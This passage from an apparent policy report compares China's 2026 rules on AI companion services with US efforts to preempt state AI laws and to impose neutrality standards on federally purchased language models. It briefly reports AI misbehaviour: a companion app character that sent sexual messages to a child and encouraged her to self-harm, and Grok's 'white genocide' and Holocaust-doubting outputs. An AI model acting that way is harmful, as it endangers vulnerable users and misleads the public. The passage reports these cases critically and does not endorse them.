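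China has long tried to limit children's use of video games and the internet, and the draft extended this approach to AI. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, write that Chinese policy circles often cited the case of an American mother who sued the company Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. Singer and Sheehan knew of no Chinese incident with as much publicity, but Song and Wen (2026), in the Chinese newspaper article *AI拟人化新规正式落地*, recount a serious case that a Chinese news site reported in June 2025. The site described an app whose character kept sending sexual messages to a girl who had said she was ten and encouraged her to cut her wrists.

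The final rules came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. The comparison below relies on Singer and Sheehan for the draft. For the final text, it relies on Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's article-by-article summary.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | April 2026 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any service that imitates a person and interacts emotionally with users | Only services with ongoing emotional interaction; customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research fall outside |
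| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent from each user | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| A user clearly raises self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Companion services with a guardian's permission | No virtual partners or relatives for any minor; a guardian's consent for other human-like services under 14 |
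| Elderly users | No imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance, risk warnings and prompt help |

The government narrowed the rules mostly where they would have burdened companies the most. Under the draft's definition, almost any chatbot that responds to a sad message might have counted as anthropomorphic. The consent clause mattered even more, because nearly all Chinese AI companies train their models on what users type, and existing standards let them do so unless the user objects. In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan called this clause a prime candidate for softening because it would have badly hurt China's competitiveness in AI. Their explanation is more credible because they predicted the change.

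Lawyers disagree about how much the final text narrowed the consent clause. Latham & Watkins reads the clause as covering only sensitive personal information. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes a broader duty to get separate consent for training data and warns that companies may have to change their opt-out systems. Even the narrower reading could affect companion apps considerably, because people tell them about their health and love lives.

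The rules protect minors more strictly than the draft did, banning outright what the draft had left to parents. Providers may not generate content that incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" (the Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past) or violates the core socialist values, and their training data must also comply with those values. The rules restore the fines that the CAC dropped from its 2023 draft on generative AI, in the same amount, for companies that refuse to correct a violation or commit a serious one. If someone's life or health has been harmed, the fine can reach 200,000 yuan.

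Large companies withdrew features before the deadline. On 15 July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen shut down the feature that let users build their own characters. Tencent's Yuanbao had removed a similar one on 30 June. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University whom Song and Wen interviewed, attributes the withdrawals to high compliance costs and uncertainty about what "ongoing emotional interaction" means. He expects little effect on the rest of the industry. Doubao may also have had commercial reasons, since it had begun charging for some features, mainly for office work, in late June. Of the 133 services that completed the CAC's filing in September and October 2026, one offered human-like interaction.

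American states were moving in the same direction. California's law of October 2025 also requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to refer suicidal users to help. They must remind users to take a break after three hours, compared with two under the Chinese rules. The main difference is enforcement, which in California includes lawsuits by users and in China is left to the CAC. Singer and Sheehan suspect that Chinese officials, who follow American regulation closely, borrowed some of these ideas. Rival countries can apparently copy each other's safeguards as well as cite each other as a reason to drop them.

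In April 2026, the same spring as the companion rules, ten government bodies issued measures on AI ethics reviews, which require experts to re-examine systems that can mobilize public opinion or strongly affect people's emotions. Companies can skip the re-examination if another approval procedure has already covered the ethics, an exemption that Duan and colleagues count among the measures that reduce companies' burden. The CAC also published draft rules that would require digital humans, such as synthetic news presenters, to carry a label that stays visible throughout. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, ranks above these rules. Its first article on AI provides for state support for research and computing power, ethical norms, and closer monitoring of risks. Other amendments raise the penalties for platforms that fail to remove banned content.

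### How far confidence led to control

China has added several rules since R1, as the Carnegie Endowment's thesis would predict, but the labeling rules were already in preparation, and the rules on AI companions respond to harms that also worried legislators in California and New York. Xue describes Chinese officials as regulating AI one use at a time, writing requirements for the particular dangers of each. On that view, new rules appear when new products cause problems, regardless of how Beijing sees its position in the AI race.

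The revision of the companion draft is better evidence of the government's confidence, because a government that felt secure could have kept the expensive clauses, and this one dropped several. The planning ministry again signed the final text alongside the CAC. Guo (2026) reports in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that the text supports independent innovation in algorithms and chips and encourages companion services for the elderly. Before the revision, Singer and Sheehan had judged that China's fast progress had probably emboldened regulators "somewhat", though not enough to burden companies with many new requirements. The final rules fit that description better than they fit a return to the crackdown of 2020.

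It is harder to say whether officials held back because of the economy or because of competition with the United States. Excluding work assistants and customer service suits the AI+ campaign to spread AI through ordinary businesses, so concern for growth could explain it on its own. The weaker consent clause has more to do with rivalry, since conversations help companies train better models and American companies were not going to stop collecting them. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* points out that the draft had also excluded products for overseas users. A Chinese company could therefore still compete for foreign customers with a companion that it could not offer to teenagers at home.

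## The US campaign to override state AI laws

US states pass most of the country's AI laws. They enacted 145 in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a count by the tracking firm Multistate.ai that S&P Global reported. Since May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the Trump administration have tried to stop or weaken these laws through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. They have often argued that the country will otherwise lose the AI race to China. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of their proposals.

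### The moratorium and the defense bill

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, such as software for screening job applicants, according to Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Cantwell was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and opposed the plan.

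The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority only if its provisions concern money, so Senate Republicans turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving federal broadband funds. A revised version added $500 million to the existing $42.45 billion program. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, argues that this addition, 1.2% of the total, would let the government attach the moratorium to all the money it had already promised. But Charlie Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, reads the final drafts as threatening only states that accepted some of the new money.

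The sponsors also added an exception for laws on children's online safety, but the Senate still removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. In November, Republican leaders were again seeking support for preemption, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but congressional leaders left it out of the final text in early December. A few days later, Trump signed an executive order instead.

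### How the December 2025 order works

The White House's order of 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cannot override state laws by itself. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and as Bullock explains, only Congress, or an agency Congress has authorized to do so, can override state law. The order therefore tells several agencies to make state AI laws harder to pass and enforce.

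The campaign's most direct tool is litigation. The order gave the attorney general 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Justice Department set it up in January 2026. One suggested ground was that state laws interfere with interstate commerce, an argument the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had set out in September 2025. Bullock considers it weak. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that a state law is generally safe from this objection unless it deliberately favors local businesses. An older case, from 1970, allows challenges to laws whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with their local benefits. The rule struck down in that case required Arizona cantaloupes to be packed in Arizona to benefit the growers' reputation. But to strike down a safety law on this ground, a judge would have to overrule the legislature on whether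 the law makes people safer.

The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that may violate the Constitution. States with laws on the list would lose access to the "non-deployment" part of the broadband money, about $21 billion meant for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants, or giving them only to states that promised not to enforce their AI laws while the grant lasted.

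It is unclear whether the government can legally withhold the broadband money. Congress created the program to connect people to the internet and gave the administration no explicit power to use it against AI laws. The order claims that differing AI rules threaten broadband projects, which Bullock finds hard to take seriously. In a similar case in November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Transportation Department for tying its grants to cooperation on immigration. States would have a harder case over broadband, because the law that created the program lets courts overturn the agency's decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. Even an unlawful threat could work, since a state might drop a bill to avoid waiting years for its money. Poor, rural and often Republican states need the funds most, so the threat is weakest against California and New York, whose laws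 worry the industry more.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state transparency laws. It has authority over telecommunications services, which do not include AI models. Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who supports preemption, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility" (quoted in Bullock). The FCC was also supposed to wait for the Commerce Department to publish its list.

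The agencies soon fell behind. In April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described the assignments as difficult for agencies that needed new policies that could survive in court. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency postponed its broadband notice in March, and its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee in June that there was still "no final decision", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). White House officials also called state legislators about individual bills, a method that Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter compared to whack-a-mole.

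### The trade regulator and "truthful outputs"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that change a model's truthful outputs. It voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to publish a proposal, almost four months late. According to *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC reasons that AI companies lead users to expect a model to try to answer accurately, so a company that secretly steers answers toward an ideological aim is deceiving its customers. Under the proposal, the company cannot defend itself by pointing to a state law that encouraged the steering, and if a state law requires the deception, federal law prevails.

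A company can avoid deceiving users by telling them prominently what its model aims to do. This exception weakens the case for preemption, because a company could obey a state's anti-discrimination law, disclose that it does so, and comply with both governments. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that state laws can still be an obstacle to federal policy if they push companies to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. No court has tested either position. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, told the commission that the proposal exceeds its powers and violates the First Amendment, because it would make a federal agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough.

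### Which laws the order exempts

The order exempts three subjects by name from the legislation that White House advisers were to draft for Congress: child safety, AI infrastructure such as data centers (apart from general permitting reforms), and a state's own purchase and use of AI. The exemptions do not bind the task force or the agencies that hand out grants. A supporter could reply that the administration has little wish to attack popular laws protecting children. Bullock points out that the child safety category is vague, and that states could rewrite many of the laws the White House dislikes to fit it.

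The White House published its four-page proposal for Congress on 20 March 2026, seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Axios, the proposal read more like a list of priorities than a plan.

### State laws on information

Many of the laws at stake govern what AI systems produce or what their makers must disclose. The table shows what happened to some of them.

| State law | What it does | What happened |
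|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools | Forbids AI that undresses people in pictures | xAI sued; the Justice Department supported it in August 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | Makes developers publish summaries of their training data | A House draft of June 2026 would have overridden it |
| California's SB 942 | Includes rules on watermarking AI content | The same draft would have overridden part of it |
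| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Make developers of the most advanced models adopt safety protocols | A leaked draft of the executive order attacked SB 53; the signed order does not mention it |
| Illinois's frontier model bill | Adds an independent audit of whether developers follow their protocols | The legislature passed it almost unanimously in 2026 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Requires care to prevent discrimination by AI, with disclosure and reporting | The state replaced it in May 2026 |

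The Minnesota case fits badly with the White House's stated plans. Officials had promised not to target state laws that protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026), an Associated Press article. The Justice Department nonetheless filed a statement of interest, which gives the federal government's view in a lawsuit between other parties, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a federal judge was then considering whether to block the law while the case continued.

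Laws on chatbots and children have fared better. Both Democratic and Republican states have restricted how chatbots may interact with people, especially children. Overall, state legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. By then they had dropped some of their broadest plans, such as holding developers responsible for biased systems, and were writing more specific bills. The order is a weak explanation for this change, because governors who feared for the industry had already vetoed or otherwise derailed several of the broad bills.

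### Colorado

The executive order singles out only one state law, Colorado's 2024 law on AI used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. The law required developers, and companies using their systems, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects protected groups. They also had to keep records and disclose information about their systems. The law exempted algorithms that aim to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

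According to the order, Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results". The concern is that if a model's accurate predictions lead to different outcomes for, say, men and women, the developer will distort the predictions to make the outcomes more equal. Bullock thinks the law is bad but rejects this criticism. It contains no instruction to falsify outputs, and since it covers only discrimination that is already unlawful, it could require a distortion only if some other valid law did.

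xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026, and on 24 April the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. This was the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The executive order had envisaged that the Commerce Department would first identify laws for the task force to attack, but the Justice Department did not wait for the list. Nor did it lead with the interstate commerce argument. It claimed that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it makes companies prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting discrimination in favor of diversity.

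No court decided the question. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which companies must comply with from 1 January 2027. The new law relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The state attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October, and enforcement remained suspended (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

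Colorado's leaders had wanted to change the state's AI law long before the lawsuit against it. Polis, a Democrat, signed the law with misgivings and later supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that Attorney General Phil Weiser was also skeptical. The legislature had already postponed the law in August 2025, months before Trump's order. The state then weakened it five weeks after the lawsuit and three weeks after the Justice Department stepped in. That timing makes the federal campaign look successful, and the legal pressure may have hurried the legislature.

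In its July proposal, the FTC treated the rewritten version as suspect too, because a developer might still be liable when a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said public comments on the proposal would help advance Trump's goal of "expanding America’s global dominance in artificial intelligence".

### The race argument and the states' replies

The order describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", without naming China, and states that to win, "United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman from Indiana, did name China. She warned that the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by Jay Obernolte's office. When the Justice Department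 joined the Colorado case, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said that success in the race "will depend on removing barriers to innovation and adoption".

The argument for overriding state AI laws is partly plausible. A start-up with ten employees cannot study fifty sets of rules as easily as Google can. And because a company trains a model once for use everywhere, the strictest large state can in effect regulate the whole country. Two Republican members of Congress said New York's RAISE Act would make the state a "de facto national regulator".

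Many state politicians rejected the argument, including Republicans. In June 2025, seventeen Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium. Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic state senator behind the Illinois bill, responded to Trump's order by telling the Associated Press, "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent." Republicans in the Illinois legislature also voted for the bill. Doris Matsui, a Democratic congresswoman from California, objected that her state should not have to choose between its AI laws and money to connect rural areas.

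These replies mostly defend the states' right to protect their residents while Congress does nothing. They leave open whether state laws slow American companies down, and Polis, a Democratic governor, thought they did. Bullock observes that SB 53 requires safety protocols of a kind that every frontier developer already writes and publishes. If so, complying with it adds little to those companies' work, and China gains little from it. Colorado's original law was more burdensome because it required companies to keep a long list of records.

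### From three-year preemption to a federal minimum

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. States would still have been free to regulate how people use the models. In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

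Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the difficulty of separating development from use. A document from Trahan's office listed California's training data law and part of its watermarking law among those that would be preempted. Both laws affect what the public can learn about AI systems and their output. According to the document, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term that the bill does not distinguish from preemption. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal version.

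Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

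On 23 July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill taken from the larger draft. It would bar states from placing new substantive duties on developers concerning transparency about frontier risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state laws on deployers and users, the protection of minors, government purchasing, or general subjects such as consumer fraud. Most of the information laws in the table would therefore be more likely to survive under this bill than under the June draft, although much would depend on how broadly judges read "developer".

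In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Trahan published a revised plan calling for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. This reverses the aim of the 2025 moratorium, since Congress would set minimum requirements for companies nationwide.

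The elections make a return of the moratorium very unlikely but do not guarantee a strict federal law. Juan Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. If every member votes, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans to reach the 290 votes required for an override in the House, and 11 to reach the 67 required in the Senate. States may act sooner. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and they won attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Smith (2026) expects in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the differences between state laws will continue, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

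### Rivalry, lobbying, or one national rule

The choice of targets is the best evidence that the race argument doesn't fully explain the campaign. An administration worried mainly about losing its lead would presumably begin with the laws that apply to frontier developers. But the White House removed its criticism of SB 53 before publishing the order, and the Justice Department went to court over Colorado's law on discrimination in lending and hiring, then over Minnesota's law on fake nude pictures. Shumate's remark about adoption offers a partial defense, because rules on hiring software could discourage employers from using AI, and a country can fall behind in using the technology as well as in inventing it. That defense is hard to extend to the Minnesota law. Hostility to diversity policies explains the Colorado case at least as well, and officials expressed it openly. Harmeet Dhillon,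 the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, attacked the law for spreading "woke DEI ideology".

The sequence of events suggests that companies influenced which state laws the administration attacked and how. OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state laws in March 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz published its constitutional argument three months before a version of it appeared in the order. xAI filed the lawsuits that began both court cases, and the Justice Department then supported them. This does not prove that the companies were wrong about the burden of state laws. Nor did they control Congress, which rejected the moratorium that much of the industry wanted.

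The case for a single national rule predates AI and does not depend on foreign competition. Obernolte and Trahan argued in a joint article, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that "Risks created by AI don’t stop at state lines", which is an argument for protecting everybody equally. This argument probably explains why some Democrats considered preemption. But a national rule can be strict, so the argument does not explain why the White House wanted one that was "minimally burdensome". That preference owes more to the race argument and to the companies. Trahan's federal minimum would protect people in states with weak laws or none, without freeing companies from the stricter rules of California or New York.

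## US federal standards for what AI models say

On 11 December 2025, the day Trump signed the order against state AI laws, his budget office told federal agencies in a memo to require that the language models they buy be truthful and politically neutral. Both the order and the memo follow recommendations in the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

### Speech in the AI Action Plan

The White House released its AI Action Plan, a 23-page list of proposals titled *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Most of it concerns deregulation, infrastructure and trade (text in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). One section, "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values", contains three recommendations about AI models' output.

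The first recommendation is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. Companies use this voluntary guide to identify dangers in their systems. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. NIST therefore had little to delete on that subject, though its staff could still infer from the recommendation which risks the White House did not want them to address.

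The plan also recommends that the government contract only with frontier model developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It further recommends that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI published its first such tests, of DeepSeek's models, that September.

### The order on "woke AI"

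Trump turned the second recommendation into an executive order the same day. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025) tells agencies to buy only large language models that developers have built in line with two principles:

- Truth-seeking: models answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
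- Ideological neutrality: models are nonpartisan tools that do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The last exception makes disclosure very important. A vendor can disclose a model's ideological judgments by showing the agency the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), specifications or test results. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where they can.

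The order covers only federal purchases and states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. It allows exceptions for national security systems. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Members of the public get no right to sue under the order, even if an agency's chatbot gives them a slanted answer.

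### What memo M-26-04 requires

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to write instructions for agencies. OMB issued them after 141 days in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

The memo covers any language model that an agency buys, including one inside a larger software product. It exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it there too. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork, and free open-source models, though agencies should still check those models before use.

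The agency must then ask the vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, system or data (known as a "card"), guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. For riskier uses, such as a chatbot that answers the public, the agency may also request the system prompt, the types of output that the vendor's filters block, and the results of bias tests. One such test uses prompt pairs, in which the tester asks the same question about, say, a Republican and a Democrat and compares the answers.

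Agencies may use two of the optional questions to ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with rules from a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". That wording covers US states such as California and Colorado as well as China and the European Union, so an agency could use the second question to find out which models vendors had changed to comply with state law.

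The contract should treat the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that the agency can terminate it if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending those contracts. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

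The memo is milder than the order. It repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* found that it reads more like the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the memo doesn't prohibit any particular model. The memo also leaves most of the testing to vendors. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that OMB set no minimum level of detail for the technical summaries; the one for xAI's Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

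### How agencies have applied it

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, signed an internal directive on AI (GSA, 2026) on the day of the deadline, but its contract language took much longer. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the memo. It named DEI as a dogma, banned foreign AI systems, and let the government test models with benchmarks that it did not have to disclose. It also barred models from refusing a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. That clause could have overridden vendors' own safety limits, and GSA removed it from the next draft, in June.

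Contractors and civil liberties groups still objected to the June draft. As Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, a contractors' coalition told GSA that companies reselling or integrating another firm's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which runs other developers' models on its software platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

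GSA dropped most of the neutrality language from the final version of its AI contract clause, which took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make its model accurate and objective. GSA capped the contractor's liability for removing a model at 25% of the order's value. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking will follow, so the text could change again.

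The Energy Department kept more of the original idea. Its 8 May letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), includes a clause that bars a model's default answers from favoring or disfavoring any party, ideology or viewpoint. Vendors must test for bias and fix, at their own expense, any that the government finds. If they don't do so within a set period, the department can withhold payment. For now the clause does not apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories.

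The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October, seven months after the deadline. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase, although complying with the White House's directives is mandatory.

As of early December 2026, no agency was publicly known to have rejected a model, or made a vendor change one, because of the principles. Either could have happened in private, since vendors send their documents to agencies and the public seldom sees them.

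In August 2025, more than 30 groups, most of them opposed to many of Trump's policies, asked OMB to block xAI's Grok, arguing that it was ideologically biased and therefore incompatible with the order (Axios, 2025). GSA instead offered Grok to every agency the following month, at 42 cents per agency for 18 months. The coalition wrote again in October (Public Citizen, 2025) and in February (Public Citizen, 2026). Hickok, whose organization belongs to the coalition, cites Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its responses that cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found in March 2026 that xAI had faced none.

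The administration had a legal reason to wait. The Grok agreement predates the memo, so agencies had to add the new terms only where practicable or before an extension. That does not explain why agencies kept expanding their use of Grok, as Hickok says they did.

### Diversity policy or rivalry with China

The order's text points to a domestic dispute. Trump calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and mentions neither China nor foreign competition. All three of his examples concern race or gender. In the best known, an image generator, evidently Google's Gemini in early 2024, changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Axios reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the order was mainly aimed at DEI, and also connects it with long-standing Republican complaints about liberal bias online. The administration was removing DEI from federal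 contracting generally. Miller (2026), in *Lawsuit targets Trump administration’s anti-DEI federal contract policies*, reports that a group of states sued over those wider mandates in June 2026.

Rivalry better explains the provisions around the order, including CAISI's tests of Chinese models, the memo's question about training abroad, GSA's proposed ban on foreign systems, and the Energy Department's instruction to prioritize American AI. The Action Plan put the tests of Chinese models and the neutrality standard under one heading, which made a domestic standard look like part of the competition with China.

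The neutrality standard gives American developers more to document and test, so the race argument, if the White House applied it consistently, would count against the standard. Some companies made similar arguments. Palantir told GSA that the agency's draft contradicted the administration's own priorities. Nvidia cited a letter from more than 230 companies that tied American leadership in AI to open-weight models. Publishers of those models could not have met the draft's terms. GSA relaxed the final clause, but the practical objection that a reseller cannot control someone else's model is enough to explain much of that change.

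### Trust, viewpoints and the First Amendment

The administration argues that people will rely on AI to learn and to find information, and that hidden agendas make its answers less reliable. A government that used a slanted model to summarize reports or answer citizens would pass on the distortion under its own name. This concern is reasonable whether the slant is to the left or the right. A veteran asking an agency's chatbot about benefits should not get a political lecture. The requirement to admit uncertainty would also improve many models.

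The objection is about who decides what is neutral. The order counts the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. But the prevalence and effects of unconscious bias are partly empirical questions. A model that accurately reported evidence for it would satisfy the first principle but might violate the second. Officials who treat one side's concepts as ideology, but not the other side's, are favoring a viewpoint even if they call the result neutral. OMB reduced the problem by dropping the reference to DEI, but the order remains in force.

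EPIC (2026) and three other groups told GSA that the principles were technically infeasible and open to political misuse, because nobody had defined how to measure them. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to their removal from most of the final clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had co-signed EPIC's letter, thought the shorter version would do much less harm but that an official could still use it to "force the hand of a vendor". Will (2026) quotes both in *‘Hallelujah’*.

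The First Amendment limits the government's power over private speech, but gives it more freedom over what it buys for its own use. An agency can choose the content of its website, and presumably of its chatbot's answers. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded program. This distinction is hard to apply to language models because the order concerns how companies develop a model, and companies usually sell much the same model to everyone. If a developer retrained its model to keep a federal contract, private users would get the altered answers too. The constitutional objection would be weaker if the developer only wrote a separate system prompt for government users.

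A federal court ruled on a related dispute in August 2026. After Anthropic sought safeguards against the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Trump banned its products across the government, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin held that the Pentagon could choose its vendor but that the broad measures were unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The case concerned limits on use and did not decide whether the neutrality principles are constitutional. By the same reasoning, an agency could probably decline a model it found slanted but would have a weak legal case for punishing the developer for its opinions.

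### Legal force compared with China's rules

Both countries now have official standards for the political content of AI answers, but the standards differ greatly in legal force.

| | US procurement standards | China's rules for public AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Companies whose services can influence public opinion |
| Standard | Truthfulness and political neutrality | "Core socialist values" and a list of forbidden content |
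| How officials check | Vendors' documents, and tests if an agency wants them | Assessment before launch, with at least 90% of answers to sensitive questions "correct" |
| Consequences of failure | Loss of the contract and some removal costs | No launch, or suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |

An American company that rejects the principles can no longer sell its model to the government but can still sell it to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company that rejects the content rules cannot lawfully offer a chatbot to the public. The American standards also let a model argue for a political position, including criticism of the president, when a user asks for it. In China, forbidden content is illegal even if a user requests it. Anthropic could challenge the president in court and win, while Chinese judges, according to Zhang, tend to follow official policy where the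 law is vague.

The American and Chinese systems are most alike in their vagueness. The terms "unsolicited ideological content" in the US and "positive energy" in China both give officials considerable discretion, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with officials in either country may change its model before anyone asks. US procurement rules limit that discretion to the government's own purchases. The FTC's proposal on "truthful outputs" would go further because it covers models sold to anyone.

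## TikTok and Chinese AI models in the United States

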